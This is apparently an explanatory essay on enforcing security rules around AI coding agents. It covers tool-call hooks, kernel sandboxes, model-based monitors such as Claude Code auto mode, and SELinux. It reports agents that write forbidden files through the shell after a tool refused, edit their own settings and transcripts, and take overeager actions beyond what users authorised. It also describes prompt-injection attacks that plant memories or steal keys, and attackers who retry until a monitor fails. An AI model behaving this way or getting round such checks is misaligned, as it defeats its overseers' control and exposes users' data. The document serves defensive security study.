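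A hook in a harness works like a system-call wrapper. *AEGIS* (Yuan, Su and Zhao, 2026) modifies the software libraries through which an agent receives the model's output, so that each tool call pauses for inspection. It extracts all the text from the call's arguments, including deeply nested text, and compares it with 22 patterns typical of attacks. It then applies the operator's rules and allows the call, blocks it, or holds it for a person to review.

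In tests, AEGIS blocked all 48 attacks in a prepared set. It also blocked six of 500 harmless calls, all database queries whose conditions contained the word "or", which resembles a known attack. Yuan and colleagues took the attacks from documented techniques, so the perfect score shows only that the patterns catch the kinds of attack they were written to catch. They acknowledge that AEGIS may miss new variants and does not cover calls that an agent makes outside the modified libraries.

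Even a call made through those libraries may not contain the action that matters. *ActPlane* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a script containing a command to record changes in a project's history, and later runs the script. A check on the second tool call receives only the script's name. If Ana's agent asks to run a program called "fix_references", a hook can approve that name without any evidence of what the program will do. Something may also rewrite the program between the approval and the run, which is a slower version of Watson's race.

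Long tasks leave more time for this race to occur. An agent may read a file, spend minutes on other work, and then write back a version based on what it read, destroying any edit Ana made in the meantime. Li and colleagues tested this on Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. When a script issued the tool calls, only Claude Code's file-writing tool detected that the file had changed and blocked the write. The other two products' own writing methods overwrote the newer text, and so did a shell command in all three. With a real model making the decisions, the newer edit survived in all 99 valid runs, but because the model reread the file or only added to it, not because the harness ensured it.

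Their test of path checks found the gap that Garfinkel had warned about. The researchers tried to write a file outside the agent's workspace folder, using both the file tool and the shell. In bypass mode, which turns off approval, only Gemini CLI's file tool blocked the write. It did so even when the path went up through a parent folder or used a symbolic link, two standard ways to disguise a destination. A shell command wrote to the same place in all three products.

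A model can exploit this fault even without an attacker. In five runs with a real model and no attacker, Gemini CLI's model wrote the forbidden file through the shell every time, in four of them after the file tool had refused. A model that treats a refusal as an obstacle to finishing its task will routinely look for another way to finish it.

The network checks were also incomplete. The web-fetching tools built into Claude Code and Gemini CLI check whether an address belongs to an internal machine, one that should be reachable only from inside a private network. Cloud providers use such addresses to give programs their access keys, so a stranger whose text sends an agent there may obtain the keys. Codex CLI has no built-in fetching tool. When a script issued the calls in place of a model, a shell command reached the internal machine in all three products. With a real model, Codex CLI reached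 it in all five runs and Gemini CLI in one, while Claude Code's model never tried.

### Checking the process instead of the tool

The repair is to attach the rule to the process that runs the agent's commands, so that the kernel enforces it whichever tool the model picks. A process passes its restrictions to every program it starts, so a shell, a script and anything the script launches all run under the same rule. macOS and Linux offer several mechanisms for this, which developers often combine:

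- Seatbelt, part of macOS, applies a profile that lists the files and network connections a process may use.
- Bubblewrap, a Linux tool, starts a program in a private view of the file system that contains only chosen folders. It can also remove the network.
- Landlock, a Linux security module, lets an ordinary program permanently give up access to files it does not need, without help from an administrator. Newer versions can restrict some network connections too.
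- Seccomp, a Linux filter, blocks system calls by their number and by the plain values passed with them.

Seccomp filters cannot check file names, a limit that comes from the history of wrappers. A program passes a file name as an address in memory, and a filter is not allowed to read what is stored there because the program could change it after the check. Seccomp can therefore stop a process from creating a network connection, but it cannot confine the process to one folder. Landlock can do this because it uses the kernel's internal hooks.

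In the path test, the forbidden write failed by every route in Codex CLI's default mode, which uses a kernel sandbox, but succeeded in bypass mode, with the sandbox off. Claude Code's approval prompt also blocked the write in its default mode, but that protection depends on the user's answer, and a user who approves a shell command approves everything the command does.

### The purpose of a system call

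A check in the kernel covers more paths than a check on tools, but it has less information about each action. Suppose Ana's agent has permission to use her mail provider. Whether it fetches a message from her supervisor or forwards her private files to a stranger, the kernel receives the same kinds of request, first to connect to the provider's server and then to send and receive encrypted bytes. A rule about connections therefore can't allow the agent to fetch the message but forbid it to forward the files.

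*Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for products that control agents' actions, recommends kernel checks as a backstop because a program cannot avoid them without compromising the kernel. But it does not let vendors claim compliance if they rely on kernel checks alone, because system calls don't carry the information needed for decisions that depend on context.

Zheng and colleagues measured how much this matters in software projects. They collected 64 popular projects whose developers leave written instructions for coding agents, found 1,361 rules in those instructions, and sorted the rules by what a program would need to enforce them.

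| What enforcement requires | Share of rules | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judgement about reasoning or style | 17% | Explain your reasoning before making changes |
| The contents of a file | 38% | Prefer one programming keyword to another |
| A single action | 29% | Never push directly to the main branch |
| Several actions in order, or the path that data took | 16% | Run all the tests before committing |

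Only the last two groups, 45% of the rules, suit enforcement in the kernel. Most rules that a program could enforce were also too vague to apply as written. For example, a kernel cannot enforce "Run the tests" until somebody specifies the command that runs them in this project.

ActPlane places its checks in the kernel using eBPF, a Linux facility that loads small programs into the kernel after an automatic safety check. Its rules can refer to earlier events. For example, one rule blocks the commit command unless the test command has already finished without an error. Ordinary sandboxes return only an error code, such as "operation not permitted", when they block an action. ActPlane returns a reason, such as that the commit failed because the tests had not run, so the agent can fix the problem instead of looking for another way to commit.

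On the paper's benchmark of such rules, ActPlane resolved two to three times as many violations as the alternatives, which included checks on tool calls and a kernel check without explanations. But an agent can avoid a rule that names a program by using a different program to do the same job, although its file writes and connections remain visible to the kernel.

*AgentSight* (2025) tries to recover the purpose behind an agent's actions by recording both its traffic with the model and its system calls. It uses eBPF for both, and captures the encrypted traffic at a point where the text is still readable. An investigator can then compare what the model was asked to do with what the computer did. This helps explain an incident, but AgentSight does not block actions.

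### Checking web requests in the browser

Agents that work through a web browser have this problem especially badly, because their tools are mouse clicks and key presses. A click at the same position may open an email on one page and delete it on another, so a rule about clicks is useless. Rules about navigation are little better. In *ceLLMate*, Meng, Feng and colleagues (2025) blocked an agent from going directly to a website, but it reached the site by searching for it and clicking the result.

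Their solution is to check the requests that the browser sends to the website. The browser must send the shop's server a request to place an order, whatever clicks led to the purchase. These requests are fewer than the possible clicks and have stable meanings. The website's developers, or a trusted third party, publish a list called an agent sitemap, which pairs each kind of request with a named action such as "view cart" or "place order". Policies refer to these named actions. A browser extension looks up each outgoing request in the sitemap and allows or blocks it according to the policy.

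A new form of the check-to-use race can occur in CeLLMate. A user might permit purchases under $50, but a shop's order request may not include the total, so CeLLMate reads it from the checkout page. If the agent changes the quantity and orders immediately, the extension may check the old total against the limit. Meng and colleagues therefore make the agent's actions run one at a time, each waiting for the previous one to take effect. They also let a policy count how often an action has occurred, because an agent could obey a $50 limit and still buy two carts at $49 each.

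They tested the extension on GitLab, with an agent that had permission to read and write issues. Available prompt injections rarely fooled current models, so the researchers assumed an injection had succeeded and replaced the agent with scripts that directly attempted the attacker's goals. The extension blocked all 12 attacks, including attempts to delete a project and to create an access key for an outsider.

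That result is strong evidence that the checks work when an attacker controls the agent completely. It does not measure protection against attacks that use permitted actions, such as posting a secret in a comment when the agent may comment on issues. The researchers left these attacks out by design. Mediation is also incomplete in two ways. Some sites send updates through WebSockets, which are two-way connections that stay open, and ceLLMate does not interpret their messages, which often follow a private format. And if a site's developers leave an action out of the sitemap, that action has only the protection it had without ceLLMate. As with a missing hook in the kernel, someone has to find the missing entry by hand or with a tool like the one Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger used.

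### Pairing tool-level and kernel-level checks

A tool call states a purpose but may conceal what the computer will do. A system call shows what the computer will do but not why. AgentKernel, the layer that Zou and colleagues want to put between agents and the operating system, combines the two. Suppose Ana's agent asks to correct the references in her thesis:

1. AgentKernel checks the tool call against fixed rules about tools, paths and commands. It may consult a second model about doubtful cases.
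2. It works out which files, network addresses and name lookups this one call requires. Here that might be the thesis file and no network at all.
3. A privileged background program loads that list into the kernel before the tool starts. Every process that the tool launches is subject to the same list.
4. If one of those processes goes beyond the list, the background program pauses it.
5. Afterwards, AgentKernel compares the record of what happened with what the agent had planned. This can expose steps that the model reported but never carried out.

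The developer, the operator and the present context may each set limits, and AgentKernel permits only what all of them allow. If *S* stands for a set of permitted actions, then

*S*(effective) = *S*(developer) ∩ *S*(operator) ∩ *S*(context).

An operator who grants too much by mistake cannot exceed the developer's limit.

This would close the gap that Li and his colleagues found, since a script that wrote outside the workspace would violate the kernel's list even if the tool call looked harmless. Much depends on the second step, however, because a list is easy to write for a tool that edits one named file but hard to write for a shell command that builds a large program. Nobody knows in advance every file such a command will touch, and a list broad enough to let it finish may also let an attacker's command finish.

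The choice of kernel mechanism also matters more than Zou and colleagues acknowledge. They leave open whether the list goes into eBPF probes or other system hooks. An eBPF program that reads a file's name on entry to a system call is vulnerable to Watson's race, while one attached to a Linux Security Modules hook receives the file itself.

Like the old wrappers, AgentKernel works only if the agent has no way around it. It controls the agent's connections to the model, the tools and stored data, but an agent that also holds a database password, or can open the storage folder directly, can bypass all three. Zou and colleagues state this condition but report no test of whether a working system meets it.

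### Measured coverage and delay

*Governed MCP* (2026) comes closest to counting paths. It puts its checks inside an experimental operating system written for agents, where outside programs can reach the system only through a fixed set of functions. The checks cover all 18 functions and all 20 tools that agents can call, but only for calls that wait for an answer. The paper lists six system-call paths that remain unchecked. One layer of checks uses a model to judge the meaning of each call. Without that layer, the accuracy score fell from 0.789 to 0.357 on a scale from 0 to 1.

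The table compares it with the other systems that make decisions before an action takes effect.

| System | Where it checks | Coverage measured | Added time | Known path around it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AEGIS, by Yuan and colleagues | Tool calls | 48 of 48 prepared attacks | 8.3 milliseconds per call (median) | Calls made outside the modified libraries |
| *Governed MCP* | Tool calls and system functions | 20 of 20 tools, 18 of 18 functions | 11.3 microseconds, plus 332 to 556 milliseconds for the model's judgement | Six system-call paths |
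| ActPlane, by Zheng and colleagues | Processes, files and connections | 74% of unsafe behaviours across 361 assistant tasks | 1.9% on agent tasks, up to 8.4% when compiling a kernel | Another program with the same effect |
| CeLLMate, by Meng and colleagues | Web requests | 12 of 12 scripted attacks | 7.25% to 15% on page loading, depending on the sitemap's size | WebSockets, actions missing from the sitemap |
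| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | Tool calls and system calls | None reported | None reported | Any access outside its three connections |

Even the slowest of these checks adds little delay to a task, because a model commonly takes a second or more to produce its next action.

The coverage figures are harder to use because they measure different things. AEGIS and ceLLMate report how many attacks they stopped, and Anderson's objection to tiger teams applies to both. A failed attack shows that one path has a check, but it doesn't show whether untried paths have one. *Governed MCP* counts the paths themselves, as the first criterion requires. This is possible because its designers wrote the operating system and fixed the number of paths. A coding agent on Ana's laptop has a shell, a package installer, a browser session and whatever programs she has added over the years, and nobody has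 a complete list of its paths.

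## Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach and simple enough to verify

Checking every path does little good if the agent can edit the rules that the check applies. Anderson also required that the monitor be tamper-proof and verifiable. Operating systems routinely make their monitors tamper-proof, but making one verifiable has taken far more effort.

### How a kernel protects its rules and records

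The page tables that keep Ana's editor away from the kernel's code also protect the security policy the kernel is applying. Linux also keeps the policy on disk to load at the next start, but the superuser owns those files and the kernel does not let Ana's editor write to them.

The audit log, a record of who did what, needs similar protection. When a process makes a system call that the administrator has chosen to record, the Linux kernel builds the record from its own data. It passes the record to a background program that runs as the superuser and adds it to a file Ana cannot write to. Her editor cannot avoid being recorded, because the kernel produces the record while handling the call, and it cannot change the record afterwards. An intruder who becomes the superuser can change it, so careful organisations also send a copy to another machine.

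Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI keep their settings, notes and session records in files that Ana owns. The model can therefore change these files as easily as it can change her thesis, unless a sandbox or the harness blocks the write.

### Settings and notes that an agent can change

Li and colleagues tested whether each of these products could write to its own settings files. In bypass mode, which skips approvals, all three did so in five of five runs. Gemini CLI also did so in a more restricted mode meant for editing files.

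The researchers did not test whether the products then obeyed the new settings. Christodorescu and colleagues describe an attack on Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, in which changed settings did take effect. A prompt injection could make Amp edit its own settings file, either to add the attacker's commands to the list that ran without approval or to add a tool server that the attacker controlled. Either change let the attacker run code on the developer's machine. Christodorescu and colleagues recommend preventing agents from altering such files and requiring a person to approve every change.

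In bypass mode the agent already acts without approval, so looser settings would make little immediate difference. The harm would come later, if Ana turned approvals back on and the harness loaded the altered rules. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode.

Notes can also carry an attack between sessions. All three products let the agent save notes, and Li and colleagues found that the harness put these notes into the model's input at the next session, where they served as instructions. A note in the user-level file appeared in every project. Deleting the file did not remove every copy, because the session record still contained the text.

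An attack on ChatGPT's Mac application used the same weakness. A malicious document or website made the application save the attacker's instructions in its "Memories" feature. Christodorescu and colleagues report that from then on, the application sent the user's conversations to the attacker by loading an invisible image whose web address contained their text. An ordinary prompt injection affects one task, but this one lasted until somebody removed the memory.

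### Forged session records

A coding agent's closest equivalent to an audit log is the transcript, a file in which the harness records the user's messages, the model's output and the tool results. Li and colleagues found that Claude Code and Codex CLI could rewrite their own transcripts in bypass mode. Gemini CLI blocked the attempt, but only because a filter rejected a feature of the shell command in the test. It had no specific protection for the file.

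The transcript also has a second use. When Ana resumes an earlier session, the harness rebuilds the model's input from it, so a change to the file alters what the model does next as well as the evidence of what it did. The researchers tested this in three steps:

1. They ended a session and added a harmless invented record to its transcript, in the format the product uses for a user's message.
2. They resumed the session.
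3. They inspected the input that the harness sent to the model.

All three products loaded the forged record as something the user had said, in eight of eight runs each. They ignored a record in the wrong format, in six of six runs each. The products checked a record's format but not who had written it. The researchers' first forgery had the wrong format, and from that test alone they could easily have concluded that the products were safe.

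Training a model to rank the user's instructions above text from tools does not help here, because the harness presents the forgery as the user's own message. Li and colleagues judged that this was not an exploit in itself, since an attacker first needs write access to the user's files. That is fair for their experiment, but an agent in bypass mode has this access, and a web page can influence the agent. One protection held. A resumed session did not inherit the original's permission mode, so it did not automatically skip approvals even if the original had.

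Li and colleagues propose an append-only log outside the agent that the agent's tools cannot add to or delete from. They also want each entry to identify the input that led to the action, so that an investigator can trace a deletion back to a particular web page. Digitally signing each record could expose forgeries, but only if the agent could not get the signing key. Storing the key in an environment variable would not be enough, since the agents could read the environment variables of Ana's other programs.

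### Settings that took effect before the user agreed

An attacker can also supply the settings before the agent starts. Software projects often contain a settings file for coding agents, so that everyone who works on the project uses the same configuration. When a developer first opens a project folder, Claude Code asks whether to trust it. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes a flaw in the order of these events:

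1. An attacker adds a settings file to a project. The file defines a hook for Claude Code to run automatically.
2. A developer downloads the project to review a proposed change.
3. Claude Code starts in the project folder and reads the settings file.
4. The hook runs the attacker's command.
5. Claude Code asks whether the developer trusts the folder.

Researchers reported three flaws of this general kind between mid-2025 and January 2026. The prompt asking users whether they trusted the folder worked correctly but appeared too late. In each case, Anthropic changed Claude Code so that it does not interpret or run a project's configuration until the user has accepted the folder. It advises other developers to treat opening a project like receiving a request from the internet.

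This fix gives the choice back to the user, who can still choose badly because accepting the folder also means accepting its hooks. The kernel's policy files avoid this problem because nobody can install a new policy by giving Ana a folder to open.

### Moving the boundary outside the agent

The direct remedy is to put the rules where the agent's tools cannot reach them. Anthropic compares two of its products on this point. In Claude Code, a privileged process outside the sandbox decides whether to sandbox each command. An injected prompt or a careless approval can lead that process to run a command outside the sandbox.

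Claude Cowork, a product for general office work, initially ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own kernel and files. Nothing outside the virtual machine was responsible for granting exceptions, so nobody could get one by persuasion. The user's passwords and keys stayed in the host computer's credential store. Two of the six main isolation mechanisms did not depend on the virtual machine's kernel, so they would still work if the agent gained superuser rights inside the machine.

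The strict design caused two problems. If the virtual machine failed to start, the whole product stopped working, so Anthropic moved the agent loop back outside and kept only code execution inside. Anthropic says this had little effect on security, because the virtual machine still limits the files and network connections available to that code. The isolation also meant that the software companies use to detect intrusions saw Cowork as a single process and could not see what happened inside it. Administrators can export event logs afterwards but cannot watch the events live.

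The components a company builds around a security boundary may be weaker than the boundary itself. Anthropic found that the virtual-machine software and kernel filters were dependable across its products, while its most consequential incident involved a network filter it had written. Older mechanisms have survived years of attack, which is good evidence but not the demonstration Anderson asked for.

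### What the seL4 proof established

The clearest example of such a demonstration is seL4, a microkernel. A microkernel does only the work that needs full hardware privilege and leaves file systems and most device drivers to programs in user mode, so it is far smaller than Linux. seL4 had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly code when the research group Trustworthy Systems first verified it in 2009.

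The researchers specified in formal logic how the kernel should respond to every request. They then proved that the C code does only what the specification allows, a property called functional correctness. If the specification denies a program access to a block of memory, for example, no sequence of system calls can make the verified code grant it. Testing could not establish this, because testers can try only some of the possible sequences.

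Later proofs show that, on some types of processor, seL4's machine code matches its C code, so a mistake by the compiler, which translates C into machine code, cannot invalidate the earlier result. Others show that the specification prevents a program from changing another's data, blocking its access to resources or learning its information without authorisation.

The first proof covered 7,500 lines of C and ran to 200,000 lines, or about 27 for each line of code. Trustworthy Systems reports that design, documentation, programming and verification took about 25 person-years, including the invention of new tools. People wrote the proof and a program called a proof assistant checked every step, so nobody has to rely on a person having checked it by hand.

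The verified code has since grown to about 10,000 lines. seL4 reports no functional defect in it since 2009, despite continual testing and more than a decade of use. Over the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code the proof didn't cover, including the code that starts the machine. That contrast is the best practical evidence that the proof made a difference.

The seL4 proof still rests on assumptions about the assembly code, the start-up code, the interface to the machine, the hardware itself and direct memory access, which lets a device read or write memory without going through the processor. Trustworthy Systems also notes that users may expect something of the kernel that the proved properties don't cover.

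The guarantee that one program cannot alter another's data holds only if whoever sets up the system has not given the first program write access to the second. An agent that can write to its own settings file violates a similar condition. Proving the harness correct would not help, because a correct harness would still apply the altered settings.

The effort of verification may become less of an obstacle. Anthropic reports in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) that its newest model turned the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into a form that a computer can check in 30 hours. Verifying a kernel is a different task, but it also consists largely of writing proofs for a proof assistant. Someone still has to write the specification. This is feasible for a monitor that compares a file's path with a list of permitted folders, but nobody knows how to do it for one that must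 decide whether an action is what Ana meant.

### A monitor that is itself a model

Some products give that decision to another model. Claude Code's auto mode replaces most approval prompts with a classifier, a model that labels each proposed action as safe or dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how it handles a tool call:

1. Harmless tools, such as those that read files, run without a check, and so do edits inside the project folder.
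2. Most other calls, including shell commands, go to a fast first stage. It answers only "yes" or "no" and has instructions to block when in doubt.
3. If the first stage objects, a second stage reasons about the same material and makes the final decision.
4. If the classifier blocks the call, the agent receives the reason and can try something safer. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness stops and asks the user.

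The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or tool results. Anthropic removed the explanations because an agent could use them to persuade the classifier to approve its calls, and the tool results because they may contain injected instructions. The classifier can also consider earlier calls. If an agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier is instructed to judge the script's contents, which a check of the second call alone would miss.

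The second stage greatly reduced needless interruptions, at the price of missing more dangerous actions.

| Test by Anthropic | Error counted | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real tool calls by its employees | Harmless call blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Dangerous action allowed | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | Dangerous action allowed | 1.8% | 5.7% |

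An overeager action is an attempt to help that exceeds what the user authorised. The classifier missed 17% of these, hence the often-quoted figure that auto mode catches 83%. With only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For instance, a user who had asked the agent to "clean up" a proposed change had not agreed to let it overwrite the project's history.

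Later tests gave better figures. In a study with 1,053 paid testers, auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that the researchers had planted, while the testers caught 13.6% of them. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked the classifier with artificial cases before and after improvements, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns that these attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use. The three tests used different actions, so their figures do not form a trend.

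Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a much worse result for 128 scenarios in which the user's permission was deliberately ambiguous, with auto mode missing 81% of the dangerous actions. Many of the missed actions were edits to project files, which never reached the classifier. Those misses are failures of complete mediation, and a better classifier would not have prevented them.

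### How model-based monitors fail

Li and colleagues tested how Claude Code's monitor and a similar reviewer in Codex CLI handle five kinds of failure in the underlying model's replies, including an empty reply, a dropped connection and no reply for 100 seconds. In all ten combinations the product blocked the action, though only after one to three minutes of retries. This follows Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of fail-safe defaults.

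When the monitors were working, they approved nearly all harmless actions. Codex CLI's reviewer allowed 30 of 30, and Claude Code's monitor allowed 14 of the 15 that reached it. It rejected the other as "irreversible local destruction", although the action affected only a test file. It then returned a message that the agent could try another tool, which is poor advice because another tool may be unchecked.

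The monitors' independence was weaker. Both received the text of the action, which the agent had written. Codex CLI's reviewer also received tool output and the agent's justification, both of which Anthropic removes, and Codex CLI stored the reviewer's verdict in a file that the agent could write to. Li and colleagues identified a possible route for an attack, but they did not try to craft text that would win approval for a harmful action, so they did not measure how often it works.

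Removing the agent's explanations from the monitor's input partly limits the agent's influence over the monitor, but it also makes the monitor rely more on the user's messages, which auto mode treats as evidence of consent. A forged transcript record could therefore give the agent a false instruction and the monitor a false permission. Auto mode's rule against changing the agent's own permissions does not rule out tampering, because a model decides whether each action breaks that rule.

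### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A monitor that usually works is part of what Christodorescu and colleagues call a probabilistic trusted computing base. They compare it to a processor that usually, but not always, prevents data from being executed as code. Nobody could build a memory defence on such a processor, because attackers would repeat the attack until it worked.

Suppose a monitor misses a share *p* of attacks, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that it blocks one attempt is 1 − *p*, and the chance that it blocks *n* attempts in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

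1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If the monitor misses 1% of attacks and the attacker tries 100 times, the chance that at least one attack gets through is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. Auto mode's limit on consecutive blocks reduces the number of attempts in one session, but with a 17% miss rate, an agent that persisted would still get at least one of three dangerous actions through 43% of the time. A stranger who plants text on a popular website gets a new attempt with every agent that visits. By contrast, a program that requests Ben's private file from the kernel 100 times is refused every time, as long as the permissions stay the same and the kernel has no relevant bug.

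Real attempts are rarely independent. The table compares the formula's prediction with the success of prompt injections in tests by the security company Gray Swan. The figures for Opus 4.7 come from Anthropic, those for Opus 4.5 from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and those for the two newest models from The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*.

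| Claude model | One attempt | Repeated attempts | Prediction if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 | 38% after 10, 99% after 100 |
| Opus 4.7 | About 0.1% | 5–6% after 100 | About 10% after 100 |
| Opus 4.8 | – | 5.5% after 15 | – |
| Opus 5 | – | 2.0% after 15 | – |

Gray Swan used more than one test, so the rows show only roughly how the models compare. Within the first two rows, repetition helped the attacker less than the formula predicts, probably because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If every attack failed in 95 of 100 situations and attacks succeeded easily in the other five, the average success rate could not exceed 5%, however many attempts the attacker made. But a user in one of those five would have almost no protection.

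But attackers can also learn from failure. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against attacks adapted to each one. Their automated attacks generated candidate texts, scored the model's responses, and kept and revised the most promising versions. These attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, whereas most of the original evaluations had reported success rates near zero.

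One of the 12 defences was spotlighting, which marks untrusted text. Fixed attacks succeeded against it as little as 1% of the time, but an automated search raised the rate above 95%. Nasr and colleagues also ran a competition in which more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on spotlighting. One effective trick against a different defence was to present the malicious action as a step the agent had to complete before doing the user's task.

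These researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power to find out whether a defence could be broken at all. An attacker on the open internet may learn less from each failure, but can often practise on their own copy of the same product. A low success rate for a fixed set of attacks is therefore weak evidence of how well a defence will hold up against an attacker who has time to prepare.

Newer models resist injections substantially better. No attack succeeded against Opus 5 in tests with 129 browser scenarios, according to The Decoder. In September 2026, Anthropic described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model yet on an external test of injections. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, tried 72 scenarios ten times each against Claude models running auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Without auto mode or other added safeguards, an average of 0.09% of attempts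 succeeded against the same models, so most of the resistance came from the models themselves.

The result is impressive, but it doesn't show that the miss rate is zero. Even if all 720 attempts had been independent, they could rule out only rates above about 0.4%, and at 0.4% an attacker would still have a one-in-three chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Anthropic states that the attacks were optimised against Opus 4.7, an older model that wasn't part of the test. The evaluation therefore measured how well those attacks transfer to newer models, and an attacker who adapted to the newer models might do better.

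### Using a model behind a fixed boundary

The case for model-based monitors is that they can judge whether an action fits the task. In one incident at Anthropic, an employee asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode's model-based monitor detected the mismatch. A fixed rule banning that role would also have blocked administrators who needed it. In another incident, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public website instead. Publishing there is normal in many projects, so recognizing the leak required knowing that this report was meant to stay internal.

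Anthropic considers auto mode a large improvement for people who would otherwise skip approvals, but arguably a step backwards for someone who carefully reviews every action. It still recommends human review of important changes to live systems. Such a monitor is better suited to catching an overeager agent than a determined attacker, because an overeager agent is not searching for the monitor's mistakes.

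Christodorescu and colleagues think it may be impossible to build provable defences on a probabilistic model, and recommend correcting the model's decisions with information from outside it. Their example is SkillFence, which uses a person's browsing history and installed apps to catch a voice assistant's mistakes. A sandbox can similarly limit the harm when the model is wrong. For example, an attack that the monitor misses cannot leak a password from a sandbox that contains none. The monitor also makes harmful actions inside the sandbox less frequent.

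An exercise at Anthropic in February 2026 showed why the limit has to come from outside the model. A researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine work. The prompt included an instruction to read the employee's cloud access keys, encode them and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instruction came from the user, so a monitor that judged actions by the user's wishes had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that the reliable defences were a file boundary that kept the keys out of reach and a network rule that blocked the upload whatever its purpose.

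## Mandatory access control, from SELinux to policies on agents and tools

That file boundary and network rule hold whatever the user asks for. Under mandatory access control, an administrator sets the rules centrally, and neither the user nor a running program can change them. Ordinary file permissions are discretionary access control, which lets a file's owner decide who may use it. The system then treats every program the owner starts as if it were the owner.

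### How a compromised program defeats its owner's permissions

Ana can let Ben read her thesis because she owns it. Any program she runs can do the same. If a malicious document exploits a bug to take control of her document viewer, the attacker's code can read her private keys and change the permissions on her folders so that every user of the machine can open them. The kernel allows both because the viewer's process belongs to Ana.

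In 2001, Loscocco and Smalley argued in *Integrating Flexible Support for Security Policies into the Linux Operating System* that the flaws of discretionary access control could not be fixed within that model. Its decisions depend only on the user's identity and the object's ownership, and ignore what a program is for, how trusted it is and how sensitive the data is. In practice it also recognises only two kinds of user, ordinary users and the superuser. A service that needed one privileged operation was therefore often allowed to perform all of them, as OpenSSH once was.

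Mandatory control already existed in military systems, which compared each person's clearance with each document's classification. Loscocco and Smalley considered this too narrow. It did little to limit a program to the files its job required, and it took little account of which code a process was running. It also depended on trusted programs that were exempt from its rules.

### Flask separates the decision from its enforcement

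Loscocco worked at the US National Security Agency (NSA), which had spent years developing an alternative with Secure Computing Corporation. The two organizations built two prototypes on the Mach microkernel, then moved the design to Fluke, a research operating system at the University of Utah, where it became the Flask architecture. The NSA later built Flask into Linux and released it as Security-Enhanced Linux (SELinux).

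In Flask, the security server makes every access decision. Object managers, the parts of the kernel that manage files, processes and network connections, enforce those decisions. Every process and object has a security label. When a process requests an operation, the object manager sends the security server the labels of the process and the object, the kind of object, and the permissions that the operation needs. The server returns the permissions it grants. A cache keeps recent decisions, so most checks are very fast.

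The object managers treat each label as a plain number, and only the security server interprets it. An administrator can therefore replace the whole policy without rewriting the file system. In 1974, HYDRA's designers had argued for separating policy from mechanism, and Flask turned that separation into an interface inside the kernel.

A policy change must also apply to programs that are already running. SELinux rechecks most permissions at each use, so a new rule can stop a process from reading a file it has already opened. In the 2001 version, however, a process could keep using file contents it had mapped into memory before the change. Agents have a worse form of this problem, since a policy change can't remove a secret from input a model has already received.

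Most SELinux rules use type enforcement. Each object has a type, each process has a type called its domain, and the rules list what each domain may do to each type. The kernel refuses anything that no rule allows. It calls SELinux through the Linux Security Modules hooks, after the ordinary permission check, so both checks have to pass.

### A web server and a mislabelled page

Apache is a program that sends web pages to visitors. On the version of Linux sold by the company Red Hat, it runs in the domain `httpd_t`, and the files in its standard web folder have the type `httpd_sys_content_t`. In simplified form, this rule lets Apache read its pages:

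```
allow httpd_t httpd_sys_content_t:file { getattr open read };
```

The rule specifies the domain, the type and the kind of object. The words in braces are permissions to look up a file's attributes (such as its size), open the file and read it.

Ančincová, Gkioka and Čapek, in *SELinux User's and Administrator's Guide*, demonstrate a denial. An administrator creates a page in the web folder, and Apache serves it normally. The administrator then changes the file's type to `samba_share_t`, which is meant for files that a different program, Samba, shares over a network. The ordinary permissions stay the same and still let Apache read the file. When someone requests the page again, the following happens:

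1. Apache asks the kernel for the file's attributes.
2. The ordinary permission check passes.
3. The file system's object manager asks whether `httpd_t` may look up the attributes of a `samba_share_t` file.
4. No rule allows it, so the security server refuses.
5. The kernel returns an error to Apache, and the visitor receives a "403 Forbidden" message.
6. The kernel records the denial in the audit log, with the program's name, both labels and the permission it refused.

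An attacker who had taken over Apache would get the same refusal, because the decision depends on the process's label, not on the code it is running. Renaming the file would not help either, because SELinux attaches the label to the file itself rather than to its path.

### Moving from one domain to another

Some tasks require rights that the user should not otherwise have. To change her password, Ana has to write to a file that holds every user's secret login data. SELinux solves this with a domain transition. The password program has the type `passwd_exec_t`. When Ana runs it, the kernel moves the new process into the domain `passwd_t`, which is allowed to write to the password file.

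A process can enter the domain only by running that program, and once inside it cannot start other applications. Ana's editor therefore cannot write to the password file. Neither can a confined service in its own domain, even if it runs as the superuser. In effect, SELinux lets Ana write to the file only while she uses that program.

### The price of SELinux

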